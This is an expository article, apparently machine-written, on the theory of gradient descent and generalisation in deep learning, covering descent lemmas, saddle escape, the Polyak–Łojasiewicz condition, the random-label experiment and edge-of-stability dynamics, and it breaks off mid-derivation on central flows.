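# Gradient descent stability and generalisation bounds as foundations for reliable deep learning

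## Training a neural network and predicting its errors on new data

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are functions that turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, and a network may have millions or billions of them. Training is a search for values that make the outputs match a set of examples. Two bodies of theory help assess how reliable the result is. Optimisation theory concerns whether the search settles down, and where. Statistical learning theory concerns how often the trained network will be wrong on inputs outside those examples. Mathematicians developed both for simpler models, and neither extends easily to neural networks. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin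 and colleagues (2026) observe that practitioners still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error.

### Loss, gradient and step size

The training loss is a single number that measures how badly the network fits the training examples, usually an average over all of them. Write it L(θ), where θ stands for the whole list of parameters. The gradient ∇L(θ) gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

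θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The number η is the step size, or learning rate. Computing the gradient over a million images at every step takes a lot of computation, so most practical training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples.

A network with two parameters is enough to show most of what follows. The network computes y = abx, where a is the first layer and b is the second, and has one training example, x = 1 and y = 1. The loss is L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)², with derivatives (ab − 1)b with respect to a and (ab − 1)a with respect to b. Starting from a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, one gradient descent step with learning rate η = 0.1 gives a = 1.5125 and b = 0.5375. The product ab rises from 0.75 to about 0.81, and the loss falls from 0.031 to 0.017.

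A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, as with a bowl. Every local minimum of a convex loss is a global one, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a worse minimum. Fitting y = wx by squared error gives a convex loss. Ginsburg (2020) points out in *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima* that splitting w into a product of layers destroys the convexity, even though the model can still only represent straight lines. For example, the two-layer loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² is zero at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), but ½ at (0, 0), halfway between them. The gradient also vanishes at (0, 0), so gradient descent that starts there never moves. This point is a saddle, meaning that the loss falls in some directions from it and rises in others.

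The curvature of the loss matters as much as its slope. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. In *Product-Stability*, Gan (2026) derives a formula for the sharpness at the minima of any loss that depends only on the product of two parameters. For the example here, the formula reduces to a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and about 100 at (10, 0.1).

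### Many solutions fit equally well

All three of those points have zero loss, as does every other point on the curve ab = 1, so which one training reaches depends on where it starts and the steps it takes.

Ginsburg shows that a² − b² stays constant during training if the steps are infinitely small. Training that starts at (1.5, 0.5) therefore ends near (1.55, 0.64), where the sharpness is 2.8, while training that starts at (3, 0.1) ends near (3.02, 0.33), where it is 9.2. Steps of ordinary size change the endpoint slightly. Under Gan's update rules, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², which pulls the two layers towards equal size and so towards the flatter part of the curve.

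Larger steps push gradient descent more strongly towards low sharpness. *Flatland* (2026) reports that gradient descent often ends at the lowest possible sharpness when it uses the largest step sizes that still converge. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) proves that for this kind of loss, almost every starting point has a critical step size above which gradient descent reaches no minimum. At exactly that step size, a tiny change in the starting point can lead to a minimum of any sharpness, however large, or to a saddle.

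In the two-parameter network the choice of solution doesn't affect predictions on new inputs, because every point on the curve computes the same function, y = x. Usually, though, solutions that fit the training data disagree on new inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) works through a small example. A model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has features (1, 2) and label 1, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent from zero with very small steps arrives at (0.2, 0.4), the solution closest to the origin, because every gradient points along (1, 2). If each weight is instead the square of a trained parameter, and those parameters start at tiny positive values, the weights approach (0, 0.5). Given a new input with features (3, 1), the first solution predicts 1 and the second predicts 0.5, even though both were trained on the same data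 with the same loss.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Some of it is deliberate, such as a penalty on large weights. Implicit bias is the part that comes from the optimiser rather than from an explicit penalty, and the two answers in Zhao's example show that it can depend strongly on details that seem minor. Zhao also warns that such a preference can be a bad one for the data at hand.

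### The generalisation gap and its bounds

Predicting a model's error on new data requires an assumption about how that data relates to the training data. The standard assumption is that all examples, training and new, are drawn independently from the same fixed but unknown probability distribution. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on new data from that distribution and its error on the training data. Researchers estimate this gap using a test set held back from training.

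A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on the error on new data, valid with a stated probability. The probability is there because a training sample can be unrepresentative by bad luck. The simplest bound, which Zhao derives in full, covers a finite collection of |H| candidate models and N training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate has a gap of at most

√[(ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / 2N]

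For a model fixed in advance, the training error is an average of N independent results, each right or wrong, and is rarely far from its expected value. But training picks the model after looking at the data, so the proof has to cover all the candidates at once. It does this by adding up the probabilities that each candidate's training error is far from its expected value, and the resulting bound grows with the logarithm of |H|, the number of candidates.

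With 1,000 candidates, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a useful limit of about one percentage point. A network with 1.65 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has about 2 to the power of 53 million possible settings. For the same number of examples, the limit is then about 19, or 1,900 per cent. This bound is true but uninformative, because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. A bound is called vacuous when it is no better than guessing or lies above the largest possible error. The classical refinement of this counting argument uses the VC dimension, which measures how many points a class of models can label in every possible way. This does not solve the problem by itself. Zhao notes that the resulting bounds become informative only when there are at least about as many examples as parameters.

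### The random-label experiment

One hope was that trained networks use only a small part of their nominal flexibility, so that the counting overstated what they do in practice. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 for training, and replaced every training label with a random one, which left no relationship between image and label to learn. They then trained standard image networks with SGD, using the same settings as for the true labels and no explicit regularisation (devices such as weight penalties that are meant to prevent overfitting).

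| Network (CIFAR-10, no explicit regularisation) | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

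Random guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy. The networks had memorised the random labels, and training took only modestly longer than on the true labels. The result also held on the larger ImageNet dataset, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20 per cent accuracy on the training images and 0.11 per cent on the test images. With the true labels, and still no explicit regularisation, it scored 59.80 per cent on the test images.

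Small Inception fitted its training set perfectly with both true and random labels, but the gap between its training and test accuracy was about 14 points with true labels and about 90 with random ones. The architecture, number of examples and optimiser were identical, so any bound that depends only on these must take the same value for both runs. To be correct for the random labels, it must allow a gap of about 90 points, so it cannot explain why the gap with true labels was only 14. The table also gives a second reason to reject capacity as the explanation. All four networks can fit noise almost perfectly, yet their test accuracies on true labels range from 50 to 86 per cent, and the one with the most parameters is near the bottom.

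*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the optimiser cannot be confining the search to a small set of reachable models either. If the set were small, its models could not fit arbitrary labels, and training error on the random labels would have been high. Explicit regularisation helps, but it does not account for generalisation either. Without it, small Inception's test accuracy fell by about three percentage points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 18 points to 59.80 per cent, still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing.

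These results are consistent with the classical theorems, which guarantee a small gap when the class of models is small, whatever the source of the data. A large class can still do well on some sources without that guarantee. The experiment also does not rule out bounds that depend on the labels or on the particular weights that training found.

Many theorists now argue that neural networks generalise because gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, a tendency called implicit bias. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this argument relies on the authority of an older theory, which links the simplicity of a class of models to a small gap between training and test error. They know of no comparable theorem for a single model, whose simplicity in any case depends on the language used to describe it. Results from Zhang and colleagues lend the objection some support. In linear models,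 SGD started from zero finds the solution with the smallest norm (the overall size of the weights), which is a natural measure of simplicity. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, preprocessing the images raised that norm from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two norms belong to different sets of features, but a small norm was not a reliable sign of a small error.

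### Familiar data, shifted data and attacks

Everything so far concerns average error, or how often the model is wrong, on new examples from the same source as its training data. For a network that reads road signs, those examples might be new photographs from the same cameras in the same city.

Error under distribution shift is a network's average error after the source of its data changes, for instance when it first receives data recorded in snow. A guarantee for the old source does not carry over to the new one. Suppose the network is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs from the old source. If the new source produces mostly the kind of inputs the network gets wrong, the error can approach 100 per cent with no change to the network.

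Error under attack is the error when an adversary makes the most damaging change to each input within some limit, such as a small change to every pixel. This error can be high even when mistakes are rare, if almost every ordinary input lies close to one that the network gets wrong. Robustness means keeping error low under shift or attack. Zhao lists shift and attack among the matters that standard generalisation bounds do not address, and adds that a guarantee against attack may need a threat model (a statement of what the attacker can do), which natural shift does not provide.

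### Three meanings of stability

The literature uses the word "stability" for three different properties.

A training path is stable if the parameters do not diverge and the loss falls over the long run. Simon and colleagues describe networks trained on CIFAR-10 whose sharpness rises to around 2/η and stays near that value while the loss keeps falling unevenly. This regime is called the edge of stability.

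A minimum is stable for a given step size if gradient descent stays near it once it gets close. With step size η = 0.1, the minimum at (1, 1) on the curve ab = 1 is stable because each step shrinks a small error in ab by about a fifth. The minimum at (10, 0.1) on the same curve is unstable because each step near it makes the error about nine times larger and flips its sign.

Algorithmic stability measures how little a training algorithm's output changes when one training example is replaced. For example, an algorithm that always predicts the average of its 1,000 training labels, each between 0 and 1, is very stable because replacing one label changes the prediction by at most 0.001.

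A network can have one of these properties without the other, as the random-label runs show. Training went smoothly and converged quickly once the fitting began. Yet replacing a single training image would have changed the network's answer for the removed image from a memorised label to a guess. Zhao proves that the average change in loss on the swapped example equals the expected generalisation gap, which is about 90 percentage points for small Inception on random labels.

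## What is proved about gradient descent with small steps

With step size η = 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle at the minimum (10, 0.1) because the loss curves too sharply there. Classical theory excludes such cases by assuming an upper bound on the curvature and requiring a step size small enough for that bound.

### The descent lemma

A loss is β-smooth if, between any two points, its gradient changes by at most β times the distance between them. For a loss with second derivatives, this means that the curvature never exceeds β in any direction. The loss then stays below a parabola of curvature β drawn from the current point. For any move v, of length ‖v‖,

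L(θ + v) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·v + (β/2)‖v‖²

A gradient descent step is the move v = −η∇L(θ). Substituting it turns the middle term into −η‖∇L(θ)‖² and the last into (βη²/2)‖∇L(θ)‖², which gives

L(θ − η∇L(θ)) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − ηβ/2)‖∇L(θ)‖²

If the gradient of the loss L is β-Lipschitz, every gradient descent step with step size η below 2/β lowers the loss, unless the gradient is already zero. This follows from the descent lemma, a standard tool in textbooks such as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). The guaranteed drop is largest at η = 1/β, where it equals ‖∇L(θ)‖²/(2β).

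The drops over T steps cannot add up to more than L₀ − L*, the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss. At η = 1/β, the squared gradients along the path therefore sum to at most 2β(L₀ − L*). The smallest of them is no larger than their average, so

smallest ‖∇L‖² over T steps ≤ 2β(L₀ − L*)/T

A classifier that starts by guessing evenly among ten classes has an initial cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, of about 2.3. If β = 100 and the lowest possible loss is zero, then after 10,000 steps the bound is 2 × 100 × 2.3 / 10,000 = 0.046, so at some point on the path the length of the gradient was at most √0.046, or about 0.21. Halving this limit on the length takes four times as many steps. The formula does not include the number of parameters. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) gives this as a reason why gradient descent suits very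 large problems.

A model can be poor even when the gradient is small. In the two-parameter network with loss ½(ab − 1)², the gradient at (0.01, 0.01) has length 0.014, far below 0.21, but the loss is almost 0.5 and the network predicts 0.0001 where the label is 1. Even a training loss of zero would not establish how well the model does on new data, as the random-label experiment showed.

### Saddle points

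The point (0.01, 0.01) has a small gradient because it lies near the saddle at (0, 0). The Hessian at the saddle has eigenvalue +1 along (1, −1) and −1 along (1, 1). A saddle is strict if its Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue, so this one is strict. In *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) prove that gradient descent with a random start and a step size below 1/β has zero probability of converging to a given strict saddle.

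The two-parameter network shows why. With η = 0.1, gradient descent started at (0.5, −0.5) moves to (0.4375, −0.4375) and continues along the line a = −b into the saddle. But near the saddle each step multiplies a + b by about 1.1, so any departure from that line grows until gradient descent escapes. A random start has probability zero of landing exactly on the line.

The general proof follows the same pattern. Near a saddle, each step multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, which exceeds 1 when λ is negative. The points that fail to escape form a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so it has no volume. When η is below 1/β, each step is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, so the starting points that lead to this surface also have no volume. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* assumes a single β for the whole space. *Gradient Descent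 Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to some losses without one.

The theorem covers only strict saddles, and deep networks can have saddles that are not strict. Adding a third layer to the example gives the loss ½(abc − 1)², whose second derivatives all vanish at the origin, so the saddle there is not strict. Avoiding saddles also guarantees at best a local minimum. In some problems this is enough, because every local minimum is global. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) describes many such problems, but cautions that convergence with probability one may be slow.

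How slow gradient descent can be depends on how many saddles lie on its path. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, first consider the single saddle x₁² − x₂² with η = 1/4. Each step halves x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 1.5. Gradient descent gets more than one unit away from the saddle in 6 steps if it starts at x₂ = 0.1, and in 35 steps if it starts at x₂ = 0.000001. It therefore escapes a single saddle quickly unless it starts extremely close to the line x₂ = 0.

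Du and colleagues then construct a smooth loss in d dimensions on which gradient descent passes d saddles in turn. While it escapes one, it moves closer to the next, and the escape time grows by a constant factor at every saddle. If that factor were 2 and the first escape took 10 steps, the twenty-first would take about ten million. Plain gradient descent started at a random point in a cube stays well away from every minimum for a number of steps exponential in d. Zuo (2020), in *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2*, finds a slow case with just two parameters. These constructions rule out a general guarantee of fast convergence, but they are not evidence that real networks get stuck this way.

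Adding a little noise can help gradient descent escape saddle points. The method that Jin and colleagues analyse runs gradient descent until the gradient is small, then moves the parameters to a random point in a tiny ball around them. It waits at least a set number of steps before making another random move. The starting points from which gradient descent gets stuck form a thin band around the saddle, so a random move rarely lands in it. With high probability, the method reaches a point where the gradient's norm is at most ε and the loss curves downwards by no more than √(ρε) in any direction, where ρ limits how fast the Hessian changes.

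Up to logarithmic factors, this takes β(L₀ − L*)/ε² steps, the same order as reaching a small gradient alone. The number of steps grows with the number of parameters d as (log d)⁴, while an earlier analysis of noisy gradient descent needed at least d⁴ steps. For a million parameters, (log d)⁴ is roughly 36,000, which is still large but far smaller than d⁴, which is 10²⁴. The result does not automatically apply to the noise in SGD. Lee and colleagues observe that noise from sampling examples often has too little variance in some directions, and *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) adds further noise to SGD to prove that it escapes saddle points efficiently.

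### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

None of these results guarantees a low loss. The classical way to guarantee one is to assume strong convexity, which means that the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) explain in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* that this assumption fails for networks with more parameters than training examples, even close to their minima, because those minima typically form curved sets. On the curve ab = 1, for example, the points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) have zero loss, but the point halfway between them has a loss of 0.16. The midpoint of any two points on the same branch lies off the curve, however close together they are.

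The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition does without convexity. It requires some μ > 0 such that, at every point,

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ(L(θ) − L*)

In words, the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its lowest value. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, combine this with the descent lemma in two lines. At η = 1/β a step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/2β, which the PL condition makes at least (μ/β)(L − L*). After k steps, therefore,

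L(θₖ) − L* ≤ (1 − μ/β)ᵏ (L₀ − L*)

The excess loss shrinks by a constant factor at every step, which is called linear convergence. With β = 100 and μ = 1, about 1,000 steps bring an excess of 2.3 down to 0.0001. The condition allows many minima and some non-convexity. Karimi and colleagues give the example of x² + 3sin²x, which satisfies the condition with μ = 1/32 although its curvature ranges from −4 to 8.

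Ten years later, the same researchers reviewed the criticisms in a retrospective, *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2026). They recall an early objection that μ can be tiny. If μ is 0.0001 in the example above, the guarantee needs about ten million steps. They also concede that functions satisfying the condition everywhere are "basically" strongly convex. Recent theorems show that the infinitely differentiable ones become linear least-squares problems after a smooth change of coordinates.

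The most serious objection for deep learning is that standard network losses cannot satisfy the condition everywhere. The condition would make every point of zero gradient a global minimum, but the saddle at (0, 0), where the loss is ½, is not one.

### Very wide networks

The PL condition can still hold along the part of the loss landscape that training crosses. For the squared-error loss, this can be checked using the tangent kernel K. This is the n × n matrix of inner products between the gradients of the network's output on each pair of the n training examples, taken with respect to the parameters. If r is the vector of prediction errors, then L = ½‖r‖² and ‖∇L‖² = rᵀKr. The PL condition therefore holds at a point, with a target loss of zero, whenever μ is no larger than the smallest eigenvalue of K.

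For the two-parameter network, K is the single number a² + b², and the condition fails only near the origin. With more examples, K has a zero eigenvalue if two inputs produce identical gradients. No small change to the parameters can then move their predictions apart. According to Zhao, K also sets the speed of training, because each eigenvector is a pattern of errors across the examples that gradient descent removes at a rate given by its eigenvalue.

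The proof for wide networks has three parts. First, with random starting weights and enough units per layer, the smallest eigenvalue of K is above zero with high probability. Second, Liu and colleagues show that within a ball around the start, this eigenvalue changes by at most an amount proportional to 1/√width, so in a wide enough network it stays above, say, half its initial value. Third, while the parameters remain in the ball, the loss and step lengths shrink geometrically, which limits the total distance the parameters travel. If that distance is less than the ball's radius, gradient descent converges to zero training loss without leaving the ball.

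This explains how a non-convex loss can be easy to minimise, but it relies on the parameters barely moving. K then stays nearly constant, and the network behaves like a linear model built on fixed features, namely its gradients at the random start, whereas real networks learn their features from data. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) calls the fixed-feature regime lazy training and points to earlier findings that it produces worse models. K also does not depend on the labels, so the same argument covers a network memorising random labels and cannot explain why training on true labels generalises.

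Newer proofs relax some of the requirements. The retrospective by Karimi and colleagues lists results that establish local versions of the PL condition without requiring extreme width, squared error or a perfect fit to the data. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) goes beyond the fixed-kernel setting but, according to Mu and Klabjan, still requires a width greater than the number of examples times the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, that is more than 150 million units.

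### Replacing the global curvature limit

The descent lemma needs a finite β, but ordinary network losses have none. For example, the sharpness grows without limit towards either end of the curve ab = 1. Lazy training avoids this problem too, and several recent results replace the constant β with a condition that networks can satisfy.

Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, let the curvature limit rise with the loss:

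curvature ≤ H₀ + H₁(L − L*)

This condition cannot hold for all weights, because the minimum at (10, 0.1) has zero loss and sharpness 100, and other minima on the curve are even sharper. Alimisis and colleagues therefore restrict the weights, either by keeping the layers balanced in size or by penalising large weights. When a = b in the two-parameter network, for example, the curvature is at most 3.5 + 3L. Under such restrictions, they prove versions of the condition for deep linear networks, some two-layer networks and a simple transformer, the architecture behind most language models. An older condition, in which the limit on curvature rises with the size of the gradient, fails even for simple two-layer networks under the same restrictions.

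They also estimated curvature while training language models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Early in training, curvature fell roughly in line with the loss, and two image networks behaved similarly. The rule suggests taking small steps at first and larger ones as the loss falls, which matches the common practice of warming up the learning rate. But the rule describes only the opening phase of training. In the 70-million-parameter model, that phase accounted for about a fifth of the total fall in loss, and curvature began to rise afterwards.

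Mu and Klabjan prove a result for standard fully connected networks with smooth activations (the non-linear functions applied between layers), with no restriction on width, depth, starting point or data. They track how the gradient changes from layer to layer and find that the curvature of a D-layer network has an upper bound that grows like a polynomial of degree 2D − 2 in the size of the weights, multiplied by a factor that depends on the loss. Shrinking the step size to match this bound makes the loss fall at every step, and the smallest squared gradient over T steps falls at least as fast as 1/T^(1/D). If the weights stay within a known limit, a constant step size recovers the classical rate of 1/T.

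In exchange for this generality, the guaranteed convergence is very slow. With four layers, cutting the bound on the squared gradient tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps. The prescribed step size is also tiny. For a four-layer network with tanh activations, a single output, CIFAR-sized inputs, a loss of 1 and weights of total norm 10, it is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, most updates this small would leave the weights unchanged.

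In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Mu and Klabjan kept the shape of the formula but replaced its constants with one tuned number. Training was then faster and steadier than with comparable constant step sizes. Deeper networks generally converged more slowly, as the theorem suggests, but whether depth must slow training this much is still an open question. In one long run with a two-layer network, the weights kept growing after the loss had levelled off. This is consistent with the theorem, because the gradient can approach zero while the weights go to infinity.

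*Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (Ibragimov and Jentzen, 2026) instead assumes that the weights remain bounded. For networks with analytic activations, such as the widely used GELU, it proves that the weights converge to a single point of zero gradient. The proof covers full-batch gradient descent and eleven variants, including Adam, the most popular optimiser for large models. It uses Łojasiewicz's more general inequality, which holds for every analytic function and relates the gradient to a power of the excess loss near each point of zero gradient.

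The step size must shrink roughly as n^(−ν) at step n, where 3/4 < ν ≤ 1. Even at the favourable end of that range, the factor that controls the error improves only about 120-fold over a million steps. Gradient descent may also converge to a saddle point or a poor local minimum.

### The limit on the step size

The descent lemma guarantees that the loss decreases only when η < 2/β, and this limit is exact for a parabola. On the loss ½βx², each step multiplies x by 1 − ηβ. Below 2/β the parameter approaches zero, at 2/β it alternates between x and −x, and above 2/β the jumps grow. Newer results let β vary along the path or make η decay, but they still match the step size to the curvature. Small-step analysis therefore requires η < 2/β throughout training, and Gan notes that real training often violates this condition.

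## How gradient descent stays stable when steps are too large for the theory

### The 2/η threshold

On the parabola L(x) = ½Sx², each gradient descent step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηS, so x shrinks only if the curvature S is below 2/η. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. At S = 190 the factor is −0.9, so x changes sign at every step but shrinks to about half a per cent of its starting size in 50 steps. At S = 210 the factor is −1.1, so after 50 steps x is 117 times its starting size and the loss, which is proportional to x², is almost 14,000 times its starting value.

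A quadratic loss with many parameters splits into a separate one-dimensional problem for each eigenvector of the Hessian. With step size η, a single eigenvalue above 2/η makes gradient descent diverge, even if the loss curves gently in every other direction. Stability therefore depends on the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness. A quadratic approximates a neural network's loss near any given point, so one would expect training to work only while the sharpness stays below 2/η.

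### Sharpness during full-batch training

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tested this expectation by measuring the sharpness as they trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from the whole training set. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a squared-error loss and a step size of 2/600, the sharpness dipped briefly and then rose until the network reached 99 per cent training accuracy, but it stayed below the threshold of 600. They named this rise progressive sharpening.

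With η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 partway through training. The parameters then began to swing back and forth along the top eigenvector, further each time, just as on the quadratic with S = 210. About 215 steps later the swings were large enough to make the loss spike. The loss then came back down, whereas on a quadratic it would have kept growing. For the rest of training, gradient descent was at the edge of stability, with the sharpness hovering at or just above 200 and the loss rising and falling from step to step but declining over the long run.

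A further experiment showed that the step size was holding the sharpness down. Cohen and colleagues trained a network at a step size of 2/200 until it reached the edge of stability, then cut the step size to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped at the new threshold of 300.

They found the same pattern in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, with both squared-error and cross-entropy loss, in a transformer trained on text, and in three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. For one of the image networks, a VGG, they computed the gradient flow, which is the path that gradient descent follows as its steps become infinitely small. The sharpness along this path rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To avoid the edge, as the classical theory requires, gradient descent would need a step size below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and at least 16,622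 steps. That is about 50 times the 329 steps it took with η = 0.16.

Adjusting the step size during training does not remove this drawback. Cohen and colleagues tried the textbook rule of setting η to 1 divided by the current sharpness, which lowers the loss at every step. A fixed step size of 1 divided by the initial sharpness did much better, even though it often raised the loss.

Sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and it disappears in the infinitely wide networks of the lazy regime, where the Hessian hardly changes. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training, because the loss flattens out once the network predicts the correct classes with high confidence. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) reports another exception, in which the sharpness of networks trained on deliberately perturbed inputs rose early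 and then oscillated around a falling trend.

### The catapult effect

Sometimes the sharpness exceeds 2/η from the first step. Lewkowycz and colleagues found in 2020 that gradient descent may then become unstable for a while before reaching a flatter region, where its step size is small enough for stability. They called this the catapult effect. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training at the edge of stability amounts to an endless series of small catapults.

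Training a two-parameter network with loss ½(ab − 1)² shows a complete catapult. With η = 0.1, the sharpness threshold is 20. Training starts at a = 4.685 and b = 0.235, near a minimum whose sharpness is about 22. The output ab is initially wrong by 0.1, but each step flips the sign of the error and makes it about 20 per cent larger. By step 19 the error is about 1.5 and the loss has risen from 0.005 to about 1.1. The large errors also make the two layers closer in size, which lowers a² + b². Once a² + b² falls below 20, the error starts to shrink, and gradient descent converges to a minimum with sharpness of about 17.7.

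### Self-stabilisation

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains why something similar happens repeatedly at the edge of stability. The explanation needs one more term of the Taylor expansion than the classical analysis uses.

Suppose the parameters are at w + xu, where u is the top eigenvector of the Hessian at w and x is the current displacement along it. The gradient there is

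∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xS(w)u + ½x²∇S(w)

The first term is the ordinary gradient at w. The second points away from w, so a step against it carries the parameters back past w, which produces the oscillation. When S exceeds 2/η, they land further from w than they started. The first two terms appear in the quadratic approximation. The third comes from the third derivatives of the loss and contains ∇S, the gradient of the sharpness.

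This term arises because a displacement of x along u adds about ½Sx² to the loss, and S varies with position. Moving the parameters to where S is smaller can therefore reduce the loss, and the gradient of ½Sx² with respect to position is ½x²∇S.

A gradient descent step subtracts η times the whole gradient, so it includes the move −½ηx²∇S, which is a gradient descent step on the sharpness S with step size ½ηx². The oscillating term changes sign with x and nearly cancels over two steps, but the sharpness term depends on x², so it always pushes toward lower sharpness. On an exactly quadratic loss, ∇S is zero, so nothing stops the divergence.

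Damian and colleagues reduce the process to two numbers, the displacement x and the excess sharpness y = S − 2/η. To a first approximation, each step changes them as follows:

x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − ½βx²)

The first rule uses the factor 1 − ηS again, with S written as 2/η + y. In the second rule, α = −∇L·∇S measures how strongly descent on the loss raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖² measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. Progressive sharpening means that α is positive.

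Take η = 0.01, α = 10 and β = 200,000, and start exactly at the threshold with a tiny displacement of 0.0001. The two rules then give this cycle:

| Step | Sharpness | Size of the swings | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.0001 | Sharpness rises by 0.1 per step and the swings start to grow |
| 99 | 209 | 0.011 | Swings are now large enough to push the sharpness down |
| 118 | 199 | 0.037 | Sharpness is below the threshold and the swings start to shrink |
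| 135 | 189 | 0.010 | Swings are too small to hold the sharpness down, so it rises again |
| About 250 | 200 | 0.00001 | The cycle repeats |

The four stages are progressive sharpening, blow-up, self-stabilisation and the return to stability. The sharpness rises while the swings are smaller than √(2α/β), which is 0.01 here, and falls while they are larger. At their largest, the swings add about 0.14 to the loss, which appears as a spike in the training curve. For small step sizes, the two rules behave like the predator-prey equations from ecology, in which each population's growth eventually reverses the other's, so neither the swings nor the sharpness can grow without limit.

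Over many cycles, gradient descent roughly follows the path of an algorithm that minimises the loss subject to S ≤ 2/η. The loss falls steadily along this path, and the oscillation adds a bounded amount to the loss, so training can make progress even though individual steps increase it.

Damian and colleagues prove that the real path stays close to the predicted one if only one eigenvalue is at the threshold, the third and fourth derivatives are suitably limited, and α is positive throughout. The proof covers only on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, which is comparable to the length of one cycle, so it cannot establish that training eventually converges.

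In experiments the predictions held for longer. They matched the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path for a fully connected and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and for a small transformer on a text dataset. After a few cycles the swings tended to settle near √(2α/β) instead of continuing indefinitely. With logistic loss the limit on the fourth derivative sometimes failed, and the predictions needed a more general version of the equations. The dynamics also became much more chaotic once several eigenvalues had reached the threshold, which is common later in training.

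### The central flow

Several interacting oscillations are hard to follow step by step, so *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) models only the path averaged over the oscillations, called the central flow.

For one unstable direction, write the parameters at each step as w + xu, where w is now the smoothed position. Averaged over a few steps, x is zero because the swings alternate in sign, but x² is not. Call its average σ². Averaging the expansion of the gradient removes the oscillating term and leaves ∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w). If one unit of time corresponds to one step, the smoothed path follows

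dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

This is gradient flow on the loss with an added penalty on sharpness. The remaining unknown is σ², which sets the strength of the penalty. By the chain rule, the sharpness along this path changes at the rate

dS/dt = η(−∇L·∇S) − ½ησ²‖∇S‖²

In real training the sharpness stays near 2/η, so Cohen and colleagues require this rate to be zero at the threshold. Only one value of σ² achieves that:

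σ² = 2(−∇L·∇S)/‖∇S‖²

In the notation above, this is 2α/β, so the typical swing is √(2α/β). This is also the swing size at which the sharpness switches between rising and falling in the four-stage cycle. With the numbers in the table, σ² is 0.0001.

Substituting σ² back into the flow gives

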